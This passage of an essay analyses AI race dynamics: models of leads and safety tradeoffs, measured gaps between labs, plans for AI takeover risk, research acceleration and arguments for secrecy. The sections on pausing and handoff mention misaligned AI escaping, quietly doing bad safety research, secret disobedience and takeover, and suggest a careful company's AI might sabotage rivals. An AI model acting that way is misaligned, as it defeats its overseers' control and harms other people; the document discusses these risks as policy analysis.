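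Racing is stable when λ, the effective rate of disaster in a race, is at most (1 − g)α. Pacing, in which firms slow down to match safety knowledge, is stable when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β). If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, these limits are 1 and 0.5. The firms then race if λ is below 0.5 and may either race or pace if it is between 0.5 and 1. Above 1, racing is no longer stable.

Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where λ is 0.9. If the rival never slows down, a leader that slows down until the rival catches up earns about 1.5% less than one that keeps racing. If the leader expects the rival to slow down in return, it is willing to let its lead disappear, because matching speeds afterwards is worth more. So a leader doesn't always have to protect its lead to stay safe. This works only if safety knowledge doesn't start too far behind, and it is harder if firms can hide their progress, because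 a cheating firm can get further ahead before its rival responds.

Gan distinguishes two reasons labs go too fast, which are that each wants the prize and that each bears only part of the disaster risk its speed creates. In Gan's main example, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With a shared limit on research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4.1%.

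If the contest for the prize is removed first and the other problem second, removing the contest closes over 90% of this gap in risk. The contest accounts for 65% of the gap when averaged over both orders of removal. That average falls to 44% if racing has a 25% chance of catastrophe instead. These figures can't show that real labs would behave this way, because they come from an illustrative scenario and Gan chose the strength of the contest to make the labs race at the assumed speed. They do suggest that labs would go too fast even without a prize.

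Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published every capability discovery immediately, because no lab could get ahead by racing. Gan acknowledges that real publication is late and incomplete. Still, the result shows that secrecy helps to create the kind of race in which a careful project needs a lead.

### Safety that costs no speed

Representing safety as a single number leaves out the difference between precautions that slow a project down and those that don't. For example, a six-week review between stages delays the project by six weeks, but a better set of training examples may add almost no time.

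In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, suppose precautions bring every team's safety to 0.6 without slowing anyone down, and only safety above that level slows a team. The leader is still 0.2 ahead. It can now choose a safety level of 0.8, because a follower that drops to 0.6 only just catches up and gains nothing by going lower. The chance of disaster falls from 75% to 20% at an enmity of 0.8, and stays at 20% even if enmity rises to 1. A safety method that every team can use without slowing down can therefore help the leader far more than a slightly longer lead.

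Customers can create a similar minimum level of safety. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are capable and safe. The safety tax for such a product is low and may even be negative, so competition pushes companies towards safety.

But this works only for dangers that buyers notice and care about. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that healthy competition did not stop the spread of recommendation algorithms and addictive content that harm individuals and society. People kept using these products, so companies had little commercial reason to change them. In the example above, customers might raise the minimum for ordinary reliability to 0.6 but leave the minimum for preventing resistance to human control at zero.

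### Learning from accidents

If a race ends with the first powerful AI, there is no time to learn from a failure. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when firms should deploy AI that may be unsafe. They find that a first-mover advantage can make competing firms deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar, but that firms may also wait too long because they would rather learn from a rival's experiment than run their own.

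If companies can learn from a rival's accidents, being second has some value. A follower can see which safeguards failed, avoid some of the leader's delays and perhaps copy its repairs. Companies then have less to fear from falling behind, which should weaken the pressure to cut corners. Each company also has a reason to let another go first, because the leader suffers the accidents and delays that the others learn from.

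Waiting for someone else to fail doesn't help, though, if the first serious accident is the irreversible one that Yudkowsky fears.

### From capability to months

The leads in these models are mostly gaps in capability or resources, while Yudkowsky wanted a lead of a year or more. For the model of Armstrong and colleagues the conversion is simple. If total safety takes 12 months longer than no safety, a lead of 0.2 is worth 2.4 months. With enmity at 0.8, the leader can afford three months of safety work, and it needs a lead of 9.6 months to do all 12. In general, the lead it needs is

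lead = e × (time that total safety takes)

When e is 1, a careful project needs the full 12-month lead, as in the simple case where the rival does no safety work and never gives way. Anything that makes a rival's success more acceptable shortens the lead the careful project needs.

The leader also has to know how far ahead it is for the lead to improve safety. If it leads by 2.4 months but believes it leads by 1.2, it will do only a month and a half of safety work. This mistake is easy to make when rivals keep their best models private.

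Slowing down can delay a lab less than it seems. In Gan's example, a lab that halves the share of its compute that goes to capability research, from 50% to 25%, takes about 22 months instead of 18, because its supply of chips keeps growing and makes up for much of the reduction. A lead of just over four months would cover the difference if compute keeps doubling every six months.

None of this is evidence that safety takes time. Armstrong and colleagues assumed it does when they subtracted safety (s) from capability (c) in their model, and the later models also assume that safety competes with speed, performance or early deployment. The models support only the claim that, if safety is slow and the prize for winning is large, a long enough lead gives a developer room to be careful, while a short one may not help and can even make a hostile rival more dangerous.

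They also give little evidence about whether the leader would use that room. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader does use it, because it has no reason to hurry once victory is secure. Jensen and colleagues note that their result for very large advantages no longer strictly holds if developers value having advanced AI sooner for its own sake. A company with investors to repay, or one that expects its AI to cure diseases, might use part of a year's lead to finish earlier.

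## How long leads are and how one could be used

A careful project that needs an extra year for safety needs a lead of about a year, unless its rivals slow down too. In 2017, Yudkowsky asked for a year or more and considered two years adequate. By the public measures available in 2026, the leading US companies were about two months apart.

### Turning scores into months

Nobody can observe a project's lead time in advance, so analysts measure how long a follower took to reach a level the leader had reached earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

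The estimated length of a lead depends a lot on the method, because new models arrive in jumps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that a follower's score rarely matches an earlier model's exactly. An analyst can compare it with the next higher score, the next lower score, or a smooth line through all the models' scores.

For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in April 2026 and scores 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores slightly higher, was then five months old, while GPT-5, which scores slightly lower, was more than eight months old. scaling01 prefers the smooth line, which avoids both extremes but assumes steady progress between releases.

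### Leads between US companies

These are Epoch AI's scores for some of the strongest US models released between November 2025 and April 2026:

| Released | Model | Company | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 153.7 |
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 155.3 |
| 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |
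| 8 April | Muse Spark | Meta | 155.1 |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 156.2 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 |

OpenAI twice passed Google's newest model within about three weeks. Claude Opus 4.7 came out eight weeks after Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Muse Spark came out two months after Claude Opus 4.6, but each scored slightly lower than the earlier model.

Even these gaps may not be real. Epoch AI's range of plausible scores is 153 to 164 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 156 to 167 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so we can't tell from these scores which model is better.

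OpenAI's largest training run lost at most 69 days to safety measures in 2026, which is about as long as a two-month lead. A similar delay could use up the whole lead, even with precautions like OpenAI's, which were much weaker than those Yudkowsky had in mind.

### Leads over Chinese and open-weight models

The best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch AI calculated this by taking the best open-weight model on each day and finding the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that model.

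This method makes the follower appear to catch up sooner. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted a model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If an open-weight model is counted only when its central score is higher, the average gap grows to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

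To measure the gap between countries, Epoch AI counted scores within one point of each other as equal. Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap was never shorter than four months, and it peaked at 14 months just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two estimates mostly describe the same models. The shorter figure for 2026 doesn't show that China has been catching up, because it is based on different rules for counting a model as equal.

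Stanford University's AI Index found a much smaller difference, according to Business Today (2026). It reported that the performance gap between US and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model leading by just 2.7% in March 2026. But a small difference in scores can take a long time to close. Epoch AI's 8-point gap is only about 5% of the leading model's score, yet it corresponds to a delay of at least four months.

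### What public scores leave out

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind may be too low. These models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. And the leading companies don't always release their best models.

Unreleased models could make a company's real lead very different from the gap between public releases. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased in early November. Suppose a company keeps each new model private for three months, and its rival releases an equally good one two months after that. The public gap is two months, but if the rival released its model as soon as it was ready, the leader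 had the capability five months earlier. If the rival also keeps its models private for three months, the real lead is only two months.

A company therefore has only a rough idea of its own lead. If it follows a plan to use most of that lead for safety work, overestimating the lead by two months could mean finishing second.

### What different amounts of time allow

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sorted plans for avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI according to how much political will they need, and therefore how much time they provide. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five situations:

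| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years |
| B | The US government | One to three years |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none, with limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are personal judgements, but the difference between them shows how much he thinks time and effort can reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, has since described a version of the ten-year plan in *AI 2040*, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

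Yudkowsky's two years would require Plan B. The measured leads are long enough for Plan C at most, and the gaps between US companies are at the low end of Plan C's range. A company could get more time only if its government slowed its competitors or its private lead were much longer than its public one.

Greenblatt nevertheless thinks most work should go into Plans C and D. In Plan C, the company uses its lead to prepare for a quick and possibly "janky" handoff, when people let AI systems take over AI development and safety research. In Plan D, a few employees try to get as much safety research as possible from the company's AI systems and prepare for a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. In Plan E, the priority is to persuade more people to act.

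### A roadmap for a company up to a year ahead

In 2026 Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote a more detailed roadmap for Plan C, which they called a very rough draft. They assume a responsible company is one to 12 months ahead. Its leaders would slow down for several months to reduce the risk of a takeover, but would also accept a large risk to stay ahead.

The company prepares until AI makes the labour in AI research about three times as productive. Until then, its systems are too weak to threaten humanity directly or to transform safety research.

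After that point, AI becomes very useful for safety research, but also capable enough that secret disobedience is a serious concern. The company keeps improving its systems and gets them to do as much safety work as possible. It also uses them to gain more time, for example by showing governments the dangers or developing technology to check whether other countries keep agreements.

The company stops increasing capability when it has a system that could manage AI development and safety research if it were aligned. Greenblatt and Larsen chose this threshold because handing off that work doesn't require a more capable system. The company then spends most of its lead making the system trustworthy and fixing specific weaknesses, such as poor judgement about safety research.

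Finally, the company hands over to AI systems, which do almost all the work of developing their successors, deal with outside threats and make the strategic decisions. Greenblatt and Larsen think the systems would by then do these things better than people, partly because they work much faster.

The company shouldn't spend its whole lead before the handoff, because its AI systems will also need time to make their successors safe. If the alignment tax is small by then, they can give the method to competitors, who will probably use it. If it is still large, a competitor in a hurry won't use the method, and the careful company's systems will have to either stay ahead of that competitor while doing extra safety work or stop it through regulation or sabotage.

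Greenblatt and Larsen also considered having the company let its rivals overtake it. It would stop improving its systems, put all its resources into safety and give away the results. This would remove the need for a lead, but the rivals might not use the results properly, and most chief executives would refuse. Another possibility is to copy human brains into computers so that people could think as fast as AI. Greenblatt estimates, with great uncertainty, that this would take three to five years even with powerful AI and enormous spending, so it is almost hopeless for a company with a lead of a few months.

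They think that even if the company follows the roadmap, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome, because the company has so little time and so few other resources. They recommend the plan as a good use of those resources, but they expect real companies to act much less reasonably. In their view, companies will probably increase capability too quickly, pass the important thresholds without deciding what to do about them, and gradually lose control as people become too slow to follow what is happening.

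### How much research a pause buys

Suppose the company pauses for four months and AI makes its safety research five times as fast. It gets 20 months of ordinary research done, which is close to the two years Yudkowsky wanted.

But AI also helps the rival. Suppose the rival is six months behind at the ordinary pace of progress but now moves three times as fast. It catches up in two months, halfway through the company's four-month pause, when the company has done only ten months' worth of research. To still be ahead when the pause ends, the company would need to start with a lead of 12 months at the ordinary pace.

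In general, if the lead is L ordinary months, AI speeds up safety research by a factor of s and the rival moves at r times the ordinary pace, then

pause = L/r

research done = s × L/r

With a lead of six ordinary months, this gives:

| Speed of safety research | Rival's speed | Longest pause | Ordinary research done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2× | 2× | 3 months | 6 months |
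| 5× | 3× | 2 months | 10 months |
| 2× | 3× | 2 months | 4 months |
| 5× | 10× | 18 days | 3 months |

How much safety research a lead allows depends on the ratio of the research's speed to the rival's. If AI accelerates both equally, the lead allows exactly as much research as it would have without AI. If AI accelerates the rival more, the lead becomes less useful.

These figures also assume that the company uses its whole lead before the handoff, but the roadmap requires it to keep some for afterward. If it keeps a quarter, the ten months of research in the third row become seven and a half. To do two years of ordinary research at the same speeds, it would need a lead of 14.4 ordinary months, or 19.2 if it also kept a quarter for after the handoff.

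A leader with better AI might widen its lead before it pauses. Suppose it improves its systems at four times the ordinary pace while its rival manages three. Each month, its lead then grows by one month of ordinary progress, so after six months a six-month lead becomes the 12 months it needs for the full pause. But its systems will also have advanced by two years of ordinary progress, all before the safety work that the pause is for.

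### When to pause

Greenblatt and Larsen want the company to pause late because more capable AI does more research per month. Researchers can also learn more by studying a system close to the one they will hand over to. Until then, the company runs increasingly powerful systems without knowing whether they are aligned. A misaligned system could escape, quietly do bad safety research or give the next generation of systems its own goals. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some extra risk early because they expect the handoff to be more dangerous.

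Their argument is weaker if rivals speed up over the same period. Suppose a company has a lead of six months at ordinary speed. If it pauses now, when its safety research runs at twice the ordinary speed and its rival moves at one and a half times, the pause can last four months and produce eight ordinary months of research. If it waits until its research runs at five times the ordinary speed and its rival moves at three times, the pause can last two months and produce ten ordinary months of research. The research done per month rises by 150%, but the total rises by only 25%, and people have half as long to understand it.

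The case for waiting therefore depends on either widening the lead or learning things that can't be learned from weaker systems. The second is quite plausible, because nobody can test how a system behaves at a given level of capability before building something close to it.

The roadmap allows for other timings. A company that can't keep its systems under control up to the threshold should stop sooner, and one with a long lead has time to stop both before the threshold and at it. Slowing down early also loses almost none of the lead if the rival advances mainly by stealing the leader's work. Continuing past the threshold makes sense if better AI would do more useful research, but Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to limit the research by then, so smarter systems would only produce results faster than people could check them.

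### How much faster development has become

The best evidence about these speeds comes from inside Anthropic. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, where it had access to internal data and interviewed staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its conclusions, but Anthropic removed from it most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

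thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main findings. Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In other words, the company had made roughly two years of ordinary progress in one.

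According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language report, METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, and fully autonomous work played a smaller part.

The estimate could be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that reasonable changes to the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less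 tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The estimate could also be too low if AI soon takes over more of the research and progress accelerates again.

For a company planning a pause, these figures are a rough guide to how fast a strong rival could move. A lead of six ordinary months would last about three months against a rival moving at twice the ordinary pace, and a little over four at 1.4 times. The rival in the worked example moves at three times the ordinary pace, which is the top of METR's range. But METR found no clear obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this. Three times the ordinary pace may therefore soon stop being an extreme case.

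Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress across the industry, not only at Anthropic, had sped up on three of four measures since 2023, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. This figure can't be multiplied by METR's, because part of METR's "ordinary" period already included reasoning models.

Forecasts of this kind have been poor. According to thezvi, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A plan to stop at a particular threshold also works only if the company knows when it has reached it, and companies may be slow to notice. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.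 METR also thinks the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### From faster workers to faster research

Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling how fast researchers work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the difference. Cotra is at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

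AI capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple model she uses, the two matter equally:

speed of research = √(labour × compute)

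With the same compute, making research two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research moves faster, so researchers need even more help to keep up the pace. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, about 12 times, but METR considered their answers very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. If Cotra is even roughly right, Anthropic has passed the threefold gain in research labour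 that ends the roadmap's preparation phase.

The same equation gives a rough estimate of how much AI could speed up safety research. Ten times the labour with the same compute would make it about 3.2 times as fast, before easy discoveries run out. Some safety research probably depends less on compute. Raising labour's exponent from 0.5 to 0.7 to reflect this gives the fivefold speed-up in the worked example.

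A company that has paused capability work can also give its chips to the safety team. With four times the compute and ten times the labour, the original equation gives a speed-up of 6.3. This is an advantage over rivals still in the race, which need most of their chips for capability research.

### Which safety research AI can speed up

All of this assumes that AI helps as much with safety as with the well-specified tasks METR measured. It does for some safety work. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents had reduced ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and flattery of users. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

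Much of the work needed before a handoff has no reliable score. For example, a test for deception is less useful if the system can recognise the test, and somebody has to judge whether a proposed solution would work on a system that doesn't exist yet.

METR's estimate is a poor guide to how well AI can make such judgements, because it rests on tasks with answers that are easy to check. If people have to make the judgements themselves, they limit how fast the research can go. When AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of a and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

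s = 1 / (1 − p + p/a)

If judging proposals and results takes people a fifth of the time in ordinary research, and AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the whole process becomes only 3.6 times as fast. However good AI gets at the rest, the speed-up can't exceed five times. If judgement takes half the time, the limit is two times, which is no faster than METR's central estimate for capability progress at Anthropic.

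More people could share some of the judging, and a company could let its scientists concentrate on judging while AI does the rest of the work. But new reviewers would have little time to learn the field during a pause of two or three months, and a wrong judgement about one result can waste the work that builds on it.

Greenblatt and Larsen worry most about this kind of open-ended research that is hard to check. If AI is comparatively bad at it, systems will be extraordinarily good at ordinary AI research by the time they are good enough for a handoff. Rivals with similar systems would then be moving very fast. At ten times the ordinary pace, for example, they would need only 18 days to close a gap that would ordinarily take six months, which is too little time for people to check much.

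## From needing a lead to keeping research secret

The leading US companies are only about two months apart, so a careful project has little lead to lose. The third step of Yudkowsky's argument is that such a project should therefore stop telling outsiders how its systems work.

In *Six Dimensions*, Yudkowsky argues that a project must keep some of its code, designs and lessons secret from other AI researchers to have much chance of success. He thinks the challenge can't be won without a reasonable lead, and anything a careful project publishes helps the projects behind it catch up. Secrecy can also create a lead. Yudkowsky lists "closed insights" alongside computing power and skilled labour as resources that could put a project a year ahead. In 2017 he thought Google's AI company DeepMind was the obvious candidate for a two-year lead, but that it would have to keep more of its research private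 to build one.

### Closure and operational security

Closure concerns what an organisation releases, while operational security concerns what other people can take from it. A laboratory with guards and encrypted disks has no closure if its staff publish every result. One that publishes nothing has poor operational security if a spy can copy its code. Yudkowsky describes several levels of each:

| Level | Closure | Operational security |
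|---|---|---|
| Token | Staff can decline to publish a discovery, at some cost to their careers | Strangers can't wander through the building |
| Improving | A closed group inside the project keeps some ideas secret, with its leaders' approval | Staff encrypt files and sign confidentiality agreements, so an amateur can't steal the code |
| Adequate | Everyone agrees with the secrecy, and people learn only what their work requires | Even a major government would need an unusual effort to steal the code unnoticed |
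| Excellent | (Not described) | Military-grade protection |

Adequate security would require staff to pass checks like those for a government clearance, and the code to run in a guarded room with no outside network connection. Yudkowsky doubts that a project should aim any higher, because he wouldn't trust the kind of organisation that can supply military-grade protection with control of an AGI.

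Partnerships weaken both closure and security. If a project with adequate closure merges with one at the "improving" level, the result is a closed group inside a more open organisation, which rates only "improving". Security drops in the same way when one partner brings unscreened staff into the building.

The other four requirements are trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good, a deep understanding of how hard alignment is, and enough resources to get ahead.

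### A year with a dangerous system

Yudkowsky based these standards on a scenario in which a project has built a powerful system but can't yet use it safely for the one job he thinks it must do, which is to stop anyone else from destroying the world with AI. Getting it ready takes at least another year. During that time, anyone with the code could remove the safeguards, undo the design choices that favoured transparency over capability, and run the system at full power. He expects this would destroy the world immediately.

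If a thief copies the code of such a system, any lead the project had, even one of two years, shrinks to the time the thief needs to strip out the safeguards.

Yudkowsky thinks a leak to several governments would be nearly as bad as a leak to everyone. Suppose five intelligence agencies copy the code and each has a 20% chance of running it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one runs it is 67%. Each would also fear that another might run it first, which probably makes all of them more likely to run it.

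The risk also grows with the length of the dangerous period. A project with a 3% chance of losing its code each month has a 6% chance of losing it within two months and a 31% chance within a year. To reduce the yearly risk to 5%, it would have to cut the monthly risk to about 0.4%. So a project that spends longer on safety needs better security as well as a longer lead.

Today a thief would mainly want a model's parameters, and removing its safeguards might not take much work. In Huang and colleagues' tests, even ordinary reasoning training accidentally undid much of a model's safety training.

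Yudkowsky's standards are hard to justify without this scenario. If the project could make its system safe in a few weeks, or if a stolen copy could do only limited damage, good commercial security might be enough.

### A tenth of the labour

Ideas leak more easily than code because people carry them in their heads. Yudkowsky guesses that if the key ideas and design lessons leaked from a project that was on course to succeed, others could build an unaligned AGI with 10% as much labour and in less time.

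He doesn't derive this figure, but a rival with the ideas would save labour by skipping the safety work and not repeating the original project's failed attempts. If the careful project takes 1,000 person-years, with 400 spent on safety, 500 on finding out which ideas work and 100 on building the system, the rival needs only the 100 for building.

By the COCOMO II formula for ordinary software, a rival that needs a tenth of the labour would still take a little under half as long as the careful project. If the careful project takes 36 months in total, a rival starting from nothing would need 15 to 17. It would finish first if the ideas leaked while the careful project still had 18 months to go.

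This calculation leaves out computing power. Building a leading model now takes an enormous number of chips. Better algorithms reduce that number, but a rival who obtained them through a leak would still be far behind without a large data centre. Leaks most help rivals that already have plenty of chips and lack only the ideas.

### How projects lose their leads

Publication is the easiest loss to prevent, because the project chooses what to publish. It can announce a result, describe the method in a paper, release the code or release the finished model, and each of these leaves rivals with less to do than the one before. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the parameters of its reasoning model R1 and a paper on how it had trained the model, so any competitor could start from DeepSeek's results.

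Departing staff are harder to deal with. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, several of them after working on GPT-3, and by early 2026 the two companies' best models were within a few months of each other. Anthropic also raised a lot of money and hired many other people, so what its founders had learned at OpenAI explains only part of its progress. Dividing a project into closed groups limits how much any one person knows. A confidentiality agreement can stop a researcher from taking documents to a new employer, but the researcher will still remember which approaches failed.

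Preventing theft requires operational security as well as a decision not to publish. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese companies. A US jury convicted him in January 2026.

Every outsider who learns a secret becomes a possible target for attackers. METR, which handles confidential information from AI companies, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers didn't reach anything sensitive.

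A rival can also copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, which developers call distillation. The makers of s1.1-32B, the main model in Huang and colleagues' tests, greatly improved an ordinary chat model's reasoning by training it on about 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek allowed this, but Anthropic doesn't allow it with Claude, and in February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A company can block suspicious accounts and hide its model's intermediate reasoning, but it still has to give customers answers that a rival could train on.

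Finally, rivals learn something just from seeing that a method works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, but didn't publish the details of its training. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, in part to keep a competitive advantage. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 on several tests about four months later. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, so it is hard to tell how much seeing o1 helped.

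The time saved could be large, though. Suppose a rival has five promising approaches, only one of them works, and each takes three months to test. Testing them one at a time, the rival needs nine months on average to find the right one. If a competitor's product makes it obvious which approach to try, the rival needs only three months.

A company can prevent distillation and this kind of hint only by keeping the model from the public, but then it gives up the revenue, which is a serious problem for an expensive project. OpenAI (2024) says it realised in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year. A company that raises this money by selling access to its models can't stop rivals from buying it too. It can keep its newest model for internal use, as Anthropic did with several in 2026, but then its customers get an older one.

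### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had put forward much of the argument two years before Yudkowsky. OpenAI launched in December 2015, promising to make its work available to everyone so that no single company would control the technology. Alexander responded within days in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published on his blog Slate Star Codex.

The essay describes a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests is faster. Alexander had hoped that the race wouldn't be fair, because the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and run them while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless person in the world decides how fast AI develops.

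Alexander wrote that this case depends on a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from well below human intelligence to far above it very quickly, and on powerful AI being difficult to control. If progress is slow and control is easy, many people will have AIs of similar ability, and openness has the advantage of preventing a monopoly. He thought that even a monopoly would be a much smaller disaster than extinction, partly because governments have experience restraining powerful companies.

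So far, progress has been gradual enough for several companies to stay within months of one another. That is closer to the slow case, but METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic is a reason not to rely on progress staying gradual.

In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) replied that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources. If so, Dr. Amoral couldn't build one just by downloading the plans. Hibbard wanted the public to demand openness and oppose large secret projects. He was right that the most capable models would need enormous computing power, which excludes most careless people but not a careless company or government with its own data centre.

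Alexander's later Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* covers a different reason for secrecy: criminals could use freely available models for hacking or for advice on making weapons. This reason is unrelated to keeping a lead, since it would apply even if only one company were developing AI. That company could address this concern by keeping its model private while still publishing its research.

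### Sutskever's plan to close later

Alexander's essay soon reached OpenAI's founders. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from court records. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent the essay to Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's co-chairs, and warned him that making AI open source might increase the danger. Hassabis probably believed this, but OpenAI had also set out to compete with his company.

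Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, summarised the argument in a reply he wrote for his colleagues. He said that if there is a hard takeoff and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build unsafe AI. He thus answers Hibbard's objection in advance, because he assumes the unscrupulous builder already has the hardware.

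He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took the "open" in its name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI, and thought it was fine not to share the science. But he thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup."

Sutskever therefore gave a safety reason for keeping research secret later and a competitive reason for sharing it until then. Alexander had similarly wondered whether openness was a careful project's desperate attempt to attract enough help to catch up with its less careful rivals.

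When Musk later sued OpenAI, the company quoted the email as evidence that he had never expected it to publish AGI. The quotation in OpenAI's main text stops just before the remark about recruitment.

Yudkowsky would object that a project that starts keeping its research secret only when AGI is obviously near has already published most of what a rival needs. In 2021 he suggested that the rival might then need only three more months. If so, secrecy in the final stage protects little except the last few discoveries and the finished system. But a project that keeps its research secret from the start may never attract the people it needs to get ahead.

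### MIRI stops publishing by default

MIRI restricted publication much earlier. Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit.

MIRI wasn't trying to build AGI, so it had no lead of its own to protect. It worried that theories meant for alignment might also help others build more capable systems. Soares compares two ideas from mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps a lower and an upper bound for every number in a calculation. This shows how large the error could be but doesn't make anything faster, so publishing it couldn't speed up AI. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning methods that can. Soares didn't know which idea MIRI's work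 would resemble, and finding out might take years, so he favoured long delays before publication.

This worry was weaker if AGI was close, because new theory wouldn't have time to affect its development. Secrecy about basic theory therefore makes the most sense early on, whereas Sutskever wanted to increase secrecy as AGI got closer. The two plans are compatible if the first covers theory, which can take a decade to become useful to a rival, and Sutskever's covers details such as the settings for a successful training run, which a rival can use at once.

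Most of Soares's other reasons were about how fast MIRI itself could work. Its researchers had been avoiding some lines of thought in case they led somewhere dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and retreats. Explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders also took time, and he thought few outsiders would get much from them. He expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks, including fewer recruits, less feedback and more difficulty raising money, but thought MIRI would still work faster overall.

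MIRI had almost no commercial motive for secrecy, since it expected secrecy to make fundraising harder. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the policy would at least generate data on what happens when a research organisation keeps its research secret (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018).

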